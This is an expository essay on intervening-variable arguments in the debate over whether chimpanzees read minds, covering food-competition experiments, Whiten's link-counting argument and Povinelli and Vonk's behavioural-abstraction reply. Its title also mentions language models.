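# Intervening-variable arguments for attributing minds, from chimpanzees to language models

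## What an intervening variable is and why chimpanzee research needed one

In psychology, an intervening variable is an inner state that a researcher posits as the single link between several stimuli and several responses. Experimenters studying how rats find their way through mazes developed the idea in the 1930s. Since the 1990s, it has been part of a dispute about whether chimpanzees understand what other animals see and know. A similar question arises for language models when people explain a model's many different answers by attributing a few beliefs or goals to it.

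A stimulus is anything that acts on an animal, from outside or inside its body. A response is something the animal then does that an observer can measure. For example, a rat may have gone a day without water, eaten dry food, or received an injection of salt solution. Afterwards it drinks more than usual, presses a bar faster for water, and tolerates more bitter quinine in the water before it refuses to drink. One explanation connects each stimulus directly to each response, so that dry food makes rats drink more, dry food also makes them press the bar faster, and so on. Another is that every stimulus makes the rat thirsty, and thirst, the intervening variable, produces every response. In both explanations, each connection is called a link, whether it joins a stimulus directly to a response or joins either one to thirst.

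The experimenter infers thirst from the hours without water and the millilitres drunk, but never observes it directly. Still, the two explanations lead to different expectations. Suppose a hot room makes rats drink more. If thirst links the causes to the behaviours, the hot room should also make the rats press the bar faster and tolerate more quinine. There would be no reason to expect either change if each cause were linked directly to each behaviour.

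The thirst example goes back to Neal Miller (1909–2002), an American learning theorist and neuroscientist. Coons (2014), in *Neal E. Miller*, describes him as above all an experimentalist. The paper *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* reports fair agreement among learning theorists that a "drive" is an intervening variable. Such a variable connects what the experimenter does to the animal (so many hours without food or water) with the classes of behaviour that the experimenter measures.

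The term "intervening variable" comes from Edward Tolman (1886–1959), who thought that stimuli and responses alone could not explain what his rats did. *Edward Chace Tolman* (Ritchie, 1964) credits him as the first to recognise that a science of animal behaviour must include purpose and knowledge as subjects of experiment. Edwin Guthrie, a rival, wrote in 1937 about a rat that pulls a string for food. He noted that Tolman treated the rat's "expectation" as an intervening variable, but he preferred to talk about saliva and chewing movements. According to the teaching notes *Edward Tolman*, Tolman gave his most systematic account in a 1938 paper about the point in a maze where a rat must turn left or right.

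### Premack and Woodruff's question

Tolman and Miller were scientists explaining animals. Forty years after Tolman's paper, two American psychologists asked whether an animal might do some of this explaining itself. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wanted to know whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", by which they meant that it imputes mental states, such as wanting or believing, to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because whoever imputes them can use them to predict behaviour. (An experimenter's talk of thirst in a rat is a theory in just the same sense.)

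Their evidence came from one animal, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah. She watched four short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were, for example, too high or behind a box. The trainer froze each tape near its end, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem where the man had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box before he could move it.

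Premack and Woodruff favored the interpretation that Sarah took the man to want the bananas and to know how to reach them, but they conceded that this first experiment could not establish it. Sarah had been reaching and climbing for things all her life, and might have just picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence. In a later test she saw a man struggling in a locked cage, and the right answer was a picture of a key. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, raises the same doubt about this kind of success, suggesting that she may just have associated doors with keys.

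That doubt has run through the field ever since, and two terms help to state it. Mindreading is representing another agent's mental states, such as seeing or knowing, and using them to predict what it will do. Behaviour-reading is predicting what another agent will do from observable cues and regularities alone. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, prefers "mindreading" to "theory of mind" because it commits the speaker to less theory. The trouble is that the two abilities mostly yield the same predictions. An animal that sees a banana normally also has its eyes open and its face towards the banana, with nothing in between. A chimpanzee that keeps its hands off the banana in such a case could be responding to the seeing or to the face. The psychologist Andrew Whiten put the problem into the title of a 1996 chapter, *When does smart behaviour-reading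 become mind-reading?*

### Begging from people who cannot see

In the mid-1990s the best experiments pointed to behaviour-reading. Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy (1996) let young chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees chose correctly when one person faced them and the other had her back turned, but in most of the harder versions they chose at random. They were as likely to beg from a person with a bucket over his head as from one without, and they did not distinguish a blindfold across the eyes from one across the forehead. Their success in the easy version looks like a response to posture, since an animal can tell front from back without any idea of seeing. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that there was "little evidence that young chimpanzees understand seeing as a mental state" (quoted in Halina).

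Most comparative psychologists, including Tomasello, agreed at the time. But the begging test required chimpanzees to choose between two potential donors, which they do not ordinarily do. Halina points out that Povinelli and Eddy had to train theirs for hundreds of trials before they understood that a choice was expected. In 2004, other researchers used one person at a time and compared how much the chimpanzees gestured across trials. These chimpanzees were more sensitive to whether the person could see them than Povinelli and Eddy's had been.

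Almost all of the negative results came from laboratory tasks that required the ape to communicate cooperatively with a human, as Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) recount, while the suggestive stories from the wild were mostly about apes competing with one another. A chimpanzee will certainly have had food taken from it, but it may well go through life without anyone pointing out a piece of food that either of them could take.

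### Competing for food

Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, based an experiment on that observation ("conspecifics" are members of the same species). They put two chimpanzees in rooms on either side of a third room. One chimpanzee was dominant, meaning that it won when the two competed for food, and the experiment tested the choices of the other, the subordinate. Both could look under partly raised doors while a person placed two pieces of food in the middle room. A dominant chimpanzee takes all the food it can see and reach, so the subordinate's best chance of getting food was to go for a piece that the dominant could not see.

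In the opaque-barrier test, one piece of food lay in the open and the other lay on the subordinate's side of a barrier that blocked the dominant's view. Subordinates took significantly more of the hidden pieces than of the visible ones (eight animals, P<0.01; Call 2001, *Chimpanzee social cognition*). They might have been watching where the dominant was heading and going the other way. To exclude that, the experimenters gave the subordinate a small head start, so that it had to choose before the dominant entered. On some trials they also kept the dominant's door shut, so that the subordinate had no movements to watch. Subordinates still preferred the hidden piece.

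The transparent-barrier test examined whether subordinates simply like food that is next to a barrier. It replaced the opaque barrier with a clear one, through which the dominant could see both pieces, and the preference for the "hidden" piece disappeared (ten animals, no significant difference). Call puts particular weight on this result because these chimpanzees had never encountered a transparent barrier while competing with one another.

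Not everyone could reproduce these findings. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. Their subordinates also got more of the hidden food, but this could have happened simply because the dominant took the visible piece and left. Which piece the subordinate approaches first is a better test, and the subordinates showed no reliable preference in their first approach. The few animals that tended to choose the hidden piece did so whether or not the barrier blocked the rival's view. These results are a serious objection to the 2000 study, in which two experimenters judged the approaches live, without video. Juliane Bräuer and colleagues did find the original preference again in 2007, as Krachun (2009) notes, so the effect is probably real, though less robust than the first report suggested.

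The next experiments, reported in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001), tested whether a subordinate chimpanzee's choices depended on what a dominant had seen earlier. They used two opaque barriers and one piece of fruit, which always lay on the subordinate's side of one of the barriers. Twelve chimpanzees took part, nine of them as subordinates, in 33 pairs. When choosing, the subordinate always saw the same two barriers and a closed door across the room. The conditions differed only in what the dominant had been able to watch beforehand.

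To keep the dominant uninformed, the experimenter placed the fruit while the door on the dominant's side was shut. In the matching control, the door was ajar, so the dominant could watch. To misinform the dominant, the experimenter let both animals see the fruit go behind one barrier, then moved it behind the other after the dominant's door closed. In the control for this condition, the dominant also saw the move.

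Subordinates got more of the fruit when the dominant was uninformed than when it was informed, and more when it was misinformed than when it had seen the move (P<0.01 for both comparisons). In each comparison, eight of the nine animals showed a difference, all in the predicted direction. Scores did not change over the four sessions, which counts against the animals having learned the right choice during the experiment. When the dominant had seen everything, most subordinates sometimes stayed in their own cage for the full thirty seconds, staring at the closed door.

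The misinformed condition matters more than the uninformed one because it tests whether subordinates held back only because seeing the dominant at the door scared them. A misinformed dominant had also been at the door, looking at the food, and subordinates went for the food anyway. A dominant could also claim a particular spot by staring at it, but Hare and colleagues had a control for this from the 2000 study, in which the dominant could see the food and the subordinate could not. The subordinates chose at random, so nothing in the dominant's manner was drawing them to the place or keeping them away.

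In a second experiment, eight subordinates watched while a dominant saw fruit being hidden. The door then closed for ninety seconds, and on half of the trials the experimenters used that time to replace the dominant with another that had not seen the hiding. The subordinate saw its competitor before choosing, and it got more fruit when competing against the newcomer (P<0.01; seven animals showed a difference, all in the same direction). The hiding had gone exactly the same way in both conditions, so the subordinates could not have relied on a rule such as "leave the food if the door was open while the human put it there" and had to keep track of which dominant had seen the hiding.

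A third experiment, which offered two pieces of fruit, failed. The dominant had seen only one piece reach its final place, but nine subordinates showed no preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues attribute this to the dominants, which had begun following the subordinate to whichever barrier it approached (they did so on 34% of trials), so that what they had seen hardly mattered. The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. Better evidence came in 2008, when Kaminski and colleagues had chimpanzees take turns with a competitor at choosing among three buckets, two of which contained food. According to Tomasello, chimpanzees that chose second avoided the food that the competitor had watched a human hide, presumably because they expected it to be gone. Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that there was solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the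 perception and knowledge of others, but none that they understand false beliefs.

### Two places for a variable

By 2001, chimpanzees had coped with an opaque barrier, a clear one, a door that stayed shut, fruit that moved while a rival was not looking, and a rival that arrived late. A psychologist could write a separate rule for each situation. Alternatively, the chimpanzee might classify them all by whether, roughly, "she has seen it" or "she hasn't", and act on that. Whiten used the intervening variable in this way, and Call says it is attractive because the model needs fewer links between stimuli and responses.

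The claim that an animal has a certain state is easily confused with the claim that it attributes a state to another animal. When Miller placed thirst between dry food and drinking, the rat only had to be thirsty and needed no idea of thirst. In the food competition, the scientist again posits a state in an animal, the subordinate, but this state is supposed to represent a state of the dominant, which either sees the food or doesn't. The subordinate would be using "seeing" much as Miller used "thirst", to predict what another animal will do from various things it can observe.

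Derek Penn and Povinelli gave this second kind of variable a minimal definition in 2007, which Halina adopts. A mindreader has an inner state, ms, that carries information about another animal's cognitive state, cs, so that ms = f(cs). That is, ms varies reliably with cs, so the mindreader can use ms to infer cs. No animal can observe cs directly, so the mindreader has to work out ms from what it can observe, such as doors, barriers and the direction of a face. Andrews (2005) similarly describes the intervening variables in this debate as abstract concepts that the animal uses to organise behaviour.

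The chimpanzee debate is about variables of this kind. Researchers agree that apes have inner states, such as hunger, that steer what they do, but disagree about whether any of those states represents another animal as seeing something. A subordinate's success at getting fruit does not settle the question. Call, who helped run the experiments, thinks chimpanzees have a notion of seeing in others but no insight into what seeing is like for those others. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argue in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003) that a general category of observable behaviour could serve the same function as a notion of seeing.

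## Whiten's argument: one mental state in place of many separate rules

Whiten's argument starts from the fact that an animal can work out what another has seen only from the other's behaviour and surroundings. In his 1996 chapter, he therefore treated mindreading as a special kind of behaviour-reading, rather than its opposite, and asked what makes it special. His answer, first given in 1993, is that a mindreader connects what it observes to what it predicts through an intervening variable.

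He drew this as a web in a short commentary published with Heyes's *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998), a survey that found no convincing evidence of mindreading in any nonhuman primate. The left of the web shows circumstances in which an individual, X, would come to know something, and the right shows things X might then do. A primate watching X treats all the circumstances on the left as equivalent, classes X as knowing, and then predicts whichever action fits the situation. Whiten says this offers the watching primate "economy of representation".

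The argument has three steps. First, an animal's behaviour shows that several cues each affect several of its actions. Second, an intervening variable explains this pattern with fewer links than separate rules would need. Third, that variable is best described as representing another animal's mental state. Someone could accept the first two steps and still reject the third.

### Counting the links

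Suppose a chimpanzee is sensitive to three cues that another individual has not seen some food: an opaque barrier blocked its view, its back was turned, or it was out of the room when the food arrived. Suppose also that each cue affects three actions. If the other individual is a dominant rival, the chimpanzee takes the food. If they take turns choosing buckets and the rival has gone first, the chimpanzee picks the bucket with that food, since the rival had no reason to choose it. If the other individual is a helpful human, the chimpanzee points the food out.

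Without an intervening variable, a chimpanzee needs nine rules to connect three cues to three actions, one for each pairing (such as "if there was a barrier, take it" and "if there was a barrier, point it out"). With the intervening variable "hasn't seen it", it needs six links, three from the cues to the variable and three from the variable to the actions.

In general, connecting each of *m* cues to each of *n* actions takes *mn* links with separate rules and *m* + *n* with an intervening variable. The variable saves *mn* − *m* − *n* links, which equals (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) − 1.

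| Cues | Actions | Links with separate rules | Links with an intervening variable | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The two explanations need the same number of links only when there are two cues and two actions. If there is only one action, the intervening variable adds one link, however many cues there are. In course notes on the 1996 chapter, *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, Hoffman (2003) describes the same reversal without the arithmetic: the behaviourist account is more economical in simple cases, and the mentalist one becomes more economical as the cases get more complex.

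In the food competitions, Hare and colleagues used four ways to keep the dominant chimpanzee from seeing or knowing where the food was, but they measured only one action, whether the subordinate went for the food. Connecting four cues to one action takes four direct links, or five with an intervening variable, so for these experiments alone, adding the variable doesn't reduce the number of links.

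Heyes had proposed training chimpanzees on one discrimination and testing whether it transferred to new conditions, which she called triangulation. In 1998, Whiten agreed with the principle but objected that her version varied only the circumstances, the left side of the web. An animal could pass by knowing that a couple of different circumstances lead to the same outcome. To exclude this, an experimenter must also vary the outcomes. His example was the first strong test of whether children understand false beliefs, a 1983 experiment in which a character named Maxi could use his belief either to deceive his sibling or to help his grandfather. Whiten thought that a single experiment would probably never be enough.

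A second action comes from his own work. In a chapter of Sperber's collection *Metarepresentations* (2000), he describes an experiment with Panzee, an adolescent chimpanzee who had learned to point things out to humans. On ordinary trials, one person locked food in one of two boxes, hung the key on its hook and left. A helper then came in, and Panzee pointed to the box with the food. On ten special trials, the helper put the food in the box, and the other person moved the key while the helper was away. The helper therefore knew which box to open but not where the key was. Panzee pointed to the key's new location on each of the first nine special trials.

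She had pointed to the key on only 13 of 100 ordinary trials. She might just have wanted to draw attention to a key in an odd place, so Whiten added trials on which the helper had moved the key himself. On all but two of these, she pointed only to the box. Two adult males did less well. At first they pointed to the key only after the helper had started looking in the wrong place, so they could have learned what to do during the experiment.

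Panzee responded to the same kind of cue as the subordinates in 2001, which was that somebody was absent when an object moved. The subordinates used it to get food before a rival could, while Panzee used it to help. Together, these results look like part of a web linking several cues to several actions, but they come from different animals, and an intervening variable is a state of one animal. The combined results show that one chimpanzee has such a variable only if the chimpanzees are alike in the relevant way. Panzee may not be like the others, because she had spent years in intensive contact with humans, which Whiten thinks might make her exceptional. Whiten's 2013 review, *Humans are not alone in computing how others see the world*, calls the verdict of the 2000 experiments "affirmative (if limited)" and adds a decade of later evidence that apes recognise states corresponding to knowing,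 intending and inferring. This evidence makes the pattern more plausible, but a complete test would try every cue with every action in the same animals.

### What the link count leaves out

Whiten's argument concerns economy for the chimpanzee, which has fewer connections to learn and store. Whether a scientist should prefer an explanation with fewer parts is a separate question. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) also considers economy for the animal. It applies statistical criteria for choosing between models to the chimpanzee's own models of behaviour, and finds that mindreading has an adaptive advantage.

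A chimpanzee could probably manage the kind of grouping that an intervening variable requires. Andrews notes that both sides of the debate accept that chimpanzees use abstract categories, since they can learn, for example, to respond to whether two things are the same or different. But counting links leaves out the resources needed to represent a mental state. Quillien and Taylor Davies (2026) point out that representing what someone else believes can be extremely demanding. Storing another individual's complete model of the world could take as much memory as storing one's own. A chimpanzee that only registers "hasn't seen it" would need far less memory, but still some.

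The count also depends on how one draws the alternative. In the behaviour-reading explanation in Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, each circumstance gives the subordinate a separate belief, such as "there is an opaque barrier", and each belief leads to the action, so circumstances and actions are not linked directly. Four circumstances and one action then require eight links. If all four circumstances instead produce the single belief that the dominant hasn't seen the food, there are only five links, so the intervening variable reduces the count even with one action. But a mindreader presumably has to notice the barrier too. Adding those beliefs to the mindreading explanation, as Sober also considers doing, gives it nine links, again one more than the behaviour-reading explanation.

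A small saving in links is weak evidence, because a reasonable change to the diagram can reverse it. A saving of eighty links is much harder to reverse this way.

### What an intervening variable rules out

An intervening variable does more than save links. It also restricts what the animal can do, and this makes it possible to test.

Suppose that the variable has two values, depending on whether the chimpanzee takes the other individual not to have seen the food, and that the cues affect the actions only through this variable. The variable then screens off the cues from the actions, meaning that once an observer knows its value, also knowing the cues doesn't help predict what the chimpanzee will do. If a cue raises the probability that the chimpanzee concludes "hasn't seen it" by *a*, and that conclusion raises the probability of an action by *b*, then the total effect of the cue on the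 action, *w*, is *a* × *b*.

Imagine that a barrier raises the probability of the conclusion by 80 percentage points, and absence from the room raises it by 60. The conclusion, in turn, makes the chimpanzee 50 points more likely to take the food from a rival and 25 points more likely to point it out to a helper. This gives four effects that an experimenter could measure:

| | Takes the food | Points it out |
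|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 40 points | 20 points |
| Absence | 30 points | 15 points |

Multiplying along one diagonal gives 40 × 15 = 600, and multiplying along the other gives 20 × 30 = 600. The products are equal because the first is *a*₁*b*₁ × *a*₂*b*₂ and the second is *a*₁*b*₂ × *a*₂*b*₁, which are the same four numbers multiplied in a different order. So *w*₁₁*w*₂₂ must equal *w*₁₂*w*₂₁. If absence raised pointing by 45 points instead of 15, a single variable of this kind could not be the whole explanation, whereas separate rules could fit 45 or any other number.

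With *m* cues and *n* actions, separate rules have *mn* strengths that can each take any value. An intervening variable has *m* + *n* strengths, but only *m* + *n* − 1 are independent, because doubling every *a* and halving every *b* leaves all the products unchanged. The difference, (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1), is the number of independent equations that the measured effects must satisfy if there is an intervening variable. With two cues and two actions, there is one equation, even though both arrangements have four links. With three of each, there are four equations.

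Real data would never satisfy the equations exactly. The equations may also fail if the variable comes in degrees, such as how sure the chimpanzee is that its rival saw nothing. Even then, if one cue affects an action more than another cue does, it should generally affect the other actions more too.

The same restriction leads to a prediction about learning. Suppose that a buzzer always sounds when a blind comes down over the dominant's window, and that the chimpanzee learns to take food when it hears the buzzer. If it has learned a separate rule for taking food, the buzzer should not affect whether it points food out to a helper behind the same kind of blind. If it has learned that the buzzer means "can't see", it should point the food out at the first opportunity, without training. The restriction also predicts the size of the effect. In the example above, every cue affects pointing half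 as much as taking, so a buzzer that raises taking by 20 points should raise pointing by about 10.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposes something similar in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly*. He would credit an animal with representing a mental state if it has an open-ended ability to learn new cues for that state, since no fixed set of cues could explain such an ability. This seems right, but an animal could also keep learning new rules for the same action, so transfer to an untrained action is stronger evidence.

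Even a single cue can be informative if an experimenter records two responses to it. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, compares a model in which a cue causes both responses directly with one in which it causes them through an intervening variable, an inner state. The second model has three causal links instead of two, but the data may still favour it. If the cue sometimes fails to produce the inner state, both responses should tend to fail together, whereas direct links would fail independently. But hunger or inattention could also make both responses fail together, and neither has anything to do with another animal's mind.

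### When separate rules win

One case in Whiten's 2000 chapter does not fit a single variable well. He hung several objects in an arch between himself and two chimpanzees, Austin and Sherman, who could name objects by pressing symbols on a keyboard. He turned to look at one and asked, "What's that?" Nobody had asked them in this way before, but both named the first four objects almost perfectly. They also succeeded when the object was behind them, and when he turned so that they could see only the back of his head. When he kept his head still and moved only his eyes, they did no better than chance.

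A weak cue is consistent with a single intervening variable. Perhaps chimpanzees learn little from eye movements about what someone is attending to, so the *a* for eye movements is close to zero. But then eye movements should have hardly any effect on other actions that depend on the same variable. Call (2001) cites studies in which apes and monkeys did pick up the direction of the eyes independently of the head. If head direction affects both naming an object and following someone's gaze, while eye direction affects only gaze-following, the diagonal products cannot be equal, because one is zero and the other is not.

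The comparison is across different animals and methods, so it doesn't refute the intervening variable in Austin or Sherman, but it does show what a refutation would look like. A defender could add a direct link from eye direction to gaze-following, which might be a simple reflex, and keep the variable for everything else. Each such exception adds a link. With three cues and three actions, the variable saves only three links, so after three exceptions both explanations would need the same number of links, and after a fourth, separate rules would need fewer.

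### One explanation for many experiments

Tomasello and Call made the best-known version of the argument in 2006, and Fitzpatrick quotes it at length in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*. Tomasello and Call accept that a behavioural rule could explain the results of each experiment. But they argue that different experiments need different rules, most of which explain only one experiment, and that this gives the rules "a very ad hoc feeling". They add that there is rarely any evidence that the animals have had the experiences needed to learn them. They think it more plausible that apes know what others see.

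An experiment by Alicia Melis and colleagues (2006) shows why the list of rules keeps growing. A human sat in a booth with food on either side of her. A chimpanzee could reach one piece through a clear tunnel and the other through an opaque one. The human stared straight ahead and could have seen either piece. From the first trial, chimpanzees preferred to reach through the opaque tunnel, which hid their arm. They had no such preference when the human had walked away. A rule about barriers between a rival and the food cannot explain this preference, because nothing hid the food. The chimpanzee would need another rule about hiding its own reach.

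This argument differs from the link count, although *Snipping or Editing?* treats Whiten, like Tomasello and Call, as claiming that mindreading unifies many behaviours. Most of the rules connect a new cue to the same action, taking food, and for these an intervening variable doesn't reduce the number of links. It might, however, explain where the links come from. Someone who understands seeing can work out that a clear barrier won't stop a rival from finding the food and that an opaque tunnel will hide an arm, whereas someone with only a list of rules has to acquire each rule separately.

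Fitzpatrick argues that this supports Tomasello and Call much more than the number of rules does. A subordinate that has never competed around a clear barrier has had no chance to learn how rivals behave around one. A mindreader could still work out what the rival can see, either from a general grasp of when things are visible or by noticing that it can see through the barrier itself and imagining being in the rival's place. An innate rule would also need explaining, since clear barriers were presumably not common where chimpanzees evolved. The argument depends on the situations having been new to the animals, and Fitzpatrick leaves open how strong it is on the existing data.

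### Does the variable represent a mental state?

The last step, from an intervening variable to a representation of a mental state, is the weakest, because the counting and the equations are the same whatever the variable represents. Suppose a chimpanzee infers from chewing, an empty rind or a full belly that another chimpanzee has eaten, and predicts from this that it will rest, ignore fruit and not fight. "Has eaten" connects three cues to three predictions and saves three links, but it isn't a mental state.

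Stephen Butterfill, a philosopher who had relied on Whiten's criterion, accepted this objection during the symposium on The Brains Blog. He and Ian Apperly had described a simple way of tracking what others have come across, which they called registration, and had argued that it counts as mental because it is an intervening variable. Butterfill conceded that this was a mistake because, although mental states are intervening variables, not every intervening variable is a mental state, and probably not even every unobservable one is.

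Tad Zawidzki, another philosopher, went further in the same discussion, suggesting that an animal could group behaviour by the outcome it is directed at and by whether the other individual has the right relation to an object, such as having had a line of sight to it. Looking directly at a banana and glancing at it over one's shoulder would then belong to the same group. Zawidzki says that this achieves the compression Whiten wanted without the animal having to think about what goes on inside the other. Povinelli and Vonk's *Chimpanzee minds* proposes another candidate for the intervening variable, a general category of behaviour.

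The best reason for calling the variable mental is that the cues have nothing else in common. As Halina reads Whiten, a mindreader groups together all individuals that see something, even if they share no observable feature. An opaque barrier, a turned back and an absence from the room do not look alike. If an animal treats all three the same way, and treats new cases that way too, "hasn't seen it" is a natural description of what they share. But the argument works only if no observable feature, however abstract, would pick out the same cases.

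Whiten concludes that Panzee must in effect be representing whether the helper knows where the key is, because she points differently in the two cases. He says she does this by picking up the same observable signs a person would use, such as whether the helper was there when the key moved. In his view, this doesn't require her to think of knowledge as something inside the helper's head. Halina notes that some researchers would not call this mindreading, because they reserve the word for animals that understand a representation as a representation.

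## Povinelli and Vonk's reply: categories of behaviour save the same links

Povinelli and Vonk agree that chimpanzees have intervening variables, but they dispute that any experiment so far shows that one of these variables represents a mental state. In *Chimpanzee minds*, they use threats as an example. A chimpanzee about to attack may purse his lips while his hair bristles. Other chimpanzees don't have to store each occasion separately, because they can form a general category, "threat display", and expect charging or hitting to follow. Povinelli and Vonk call such a category a behavioural abstraction. According to their behavioural abstraction hypothesis, chimpanzees sort behaviour into these categories, use them to predict what others will do next, and adjust their own behaviour accordingly.

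The category "threat display" connects several signs to several responses, just as "hasn't seen it" did in Whiten's argument. It is an intervening variable, but it doesn't refer to anger or anything else inside the animal making the threat.

Povinelli and Vonk think both sides of the older debate overlooked this option. Sceptics said chimpanzees deceive one another by learning many separate stimulus-response chains, and their opponents answered that mindreading was more economical. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, Povinelli (2020) finds the same false choice in a 2004 experiment by Call and colleagues on whether chimpanzees understand people's goals. Call and colleagues argued that chimpanzees relying on past experience would have needed a separate learning history for each of the five conditions in which they responded correctly. But the chimpanzees would need fewer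 learning histories if one behavioural abstraction covered several conditions.

Halina calls the reply a "second-order behaviorism" because it treats the chimpanzee's ideas about mental states as dispensable, much as the behaviourist B. F. Skinner treated the psychologist's. Povinelli rejects the label because he thinks chimpanzees have many mental representations. This doesn't really contradict Halina, who accepts that he thinks so. Her point is about what those representations represent.

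### The mental state as an extra link

Povinelli and Vonk (2004), in *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind*, hold that a system for reasoning about mental states depends on a system for reasoning about behaviour, because a mindreader has to infer mental states from what it can observe. Andrews describes both systems in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*. The behavioural system has a store of behaviours and categories, a network of statistical relationships among them, and an ability to use these to work out what another individual will probably do. The mindreading system has all of this, plus an ability to reason about mental states.

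The two hypotheses can be drawn as chains:

- Behaviour-reading: cue → behavioural abstraction → action
- Mindreading: cue → behavioural abstraction → mental state → action

In Whiten's argument, "hasn't seen it" connected three cues to three actions with six links instead of nine. A single behavioural abstraction that covers all three cues also needs only six. If the chimpanzee then infers "hasn't seen it" from the abstraction and acts on that, there are seven. With *m* cues and *n* actions, the behaviour-reader needs *m* + *n* links and the mindreader needs *m* + *n* + 1, so the abstraction accounts for the whole reduction and the mental state adds a link.

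Povinelli and Vonk also make the stronger claim that a mindreader must make all the same inferences about behaviour as a behaviour-reader, plus others about mental states, in a passage that Fitzpatrick quotes from the 2006 reprint of their paper. A mindreader does need categories such as "facing away", or it would have nothing to infer the mental state from. But it doesn't obviously need to know beforehand how each category relates to later behaviour. Suppose a chimpanzee knows that a closed door stops a rival from seeing, and that rivals don't go for food they haven't seen. The chimpanzee can work out that a rival behind a closed door won't go for the food, even if it has never watched this happen.

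Fitzpatrick therefore thinks Povinelli and Vonk have an impoverished view of mindreading, which leaves out its use in new situations. They partly accept this. Andrews quotes them as saying that reasoning about mental states might help in relatively novel situations, but they think that in familiar ones the mental state often just "goes along" with a prediction the animal could have made anyway.

### Joe and Mary

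Povinelli and Vonk argue that behaviour-reading can also explain the experiment in which Hare and colleagues replaced one dominant chimpanzee with another, though it looks like a hard case. *Chimpanzee minds* calls the two dominants Joe and Mary. Joe watches a person hide the food, and then Mary takes his place. A mindreading subordinate would think that Joe knows where the food is because he saw it, and that Mary doesn't know because she didn't see it. A behaviour-reading subordinate would only need to think that Joe will probably go after the food because he was there and facing it, and that Mary probably won't because she wasn't there. Povinelli and Vonk explain the misinformed condition in the same way, by whether the dominant was present and facing the food when it reached its current place.

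This fits the results, but the abstraction is now more demanding. The subordinate can see a threat display as it happens, but nothing about Mary's posture shows that she did not see the food being hidden. The subordinate has to remember which individual was facing which place when the food last moved. This still counts as behaviour-reading because all of that was observable at the time, but it relies on remembered behaviour rather than current posture.

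Povinelli and Vonk don't think better controls would help. If the dominant sees something in one condition and not in another, the subordinate must be able to observe some difference between the conditions, or it couldn't respond to them differently. A critic can then base a behavioural abstraction on that difference. The objection also applies to Povinelli's own begging experiments. Even if his chimpanzees had avoided begging from the person with a bucket over her head, they could have been relying on what they had learned about people with covered faces. Povinelli recalls that he "merely blinked" when a philosopher raised this worry after a lecture in Boston, before he had seen its force himself.

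He now adds that if the food competitions are evidence of mindreading, then so were the many earlier observations of chimpanzees responding to one another's faces and eyes, and the experiments were unnecessary. This goes too far, because the experiments ruled out many particular abstractions, even if they did not rule out others. For example, a barrier that blocks a rival's view ordinarily blocks its path too, but a transparent one blocks only the path.

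### Explaining behaviour that one could already predict

Povinelli and Vonk also have an account of why chimpanzees seem to be mindreaders. They suggest that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already form behavioural abstractions about six million years ago. On this reinterpretation hypothesis, humans later evolved a second system, which works alongside the first and interprets the same behaviour in terms of mental states. *Snipping or Editing?* gives the example of a chimpanzee, who may learn that subordinates shrink away when a dominant displays. The second system would add the thought that the subordinate shrinks away because he is afraid.

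If this is right, humans and chimpanzees should behave alike in many social situations, and humans should hardly be able to avoid seeing chimpanzees as mindreaders. The resemblance would then be poor evidence that chimpanzees are mindreaders. Shared ancestry wouldn't settle the matter either, since some bats echolocate while their closest living relatives don't. But this example shows only that such a difference is possible. As Halina notes, the reinterpretation hypothesis is meant to show that animals could behave like mindreaders without being mindreaders, and it doesn't make this more likely than the alternative.

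It is also hard to see how the second system would have helped our ancestors if it only relabelled predictions that the first had already made. Andrews thinks that people attribute mental states mainly to explain behaviour, but she adds that these explanations may lead to further predictions. If they do, a mindreader should sometimes act differently from a behaviour-reader, and an experimenter could look for that difference.

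In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk grant that someone could construct an imaginary data set for which mental states, used as intervening variables, would give the more economical explanation. They also propose a test of their own, in which a chimpanzee learns how two buckets affect sight only by wearing them. But they claim that behavioural abstractions are enough to explain all the data on actual chimpanzees. Whether that is true depends largely on how many abstractions the data require.

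### One category or a list?

Suppose that a chimpanzee responds to twelve specific cues: four kinds of opaque barrier, four ways of facing away and four ways of being absent. Each cue affects the same three actions as before. The number of links depends on how the chimpanzee groups the cues:

| Connection between twelve cues and three actions | Links |
|---|---|
| Separate rules | 36 |
| One abstraction | 15 |
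| One abstraction, then a mental state | 16 |
| Three abstractions | 21 |
| Three abstractions, then a mental state | 18 |

The mental state adds a link if one abstraction covers everything, as Povinelli and Vonk say, but it saves three links if the chimpanzee needs three abstractions (barriers, facing away and absence). This is Whiten's count with abstractions in place of cues. The saving disappears if the stronger claim is right and a mindreader must also keep all nine direct links from the abstractions to the actions, which would bring its total to 27 links.

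A behaviour-reader might instead group the three abstractions under a fourth, "barrier or facing away or absent". That takes 18 links, as many as the mental state, but it doesn't explain why an animal would group these three things or how it would know what else belongs with them. It also may not count as behaviour-reading. *Snipping or Editing?* quotes Penn and Povinelli admitting in 2007 that an animal represents another's cognitive state if it treats different-looking behaviours that result from that state as one class. An animal that used the "or" list as a single category would meet this standard. Povinelli and Vonk's reply is therefore strongest where the cues share some observable feature.

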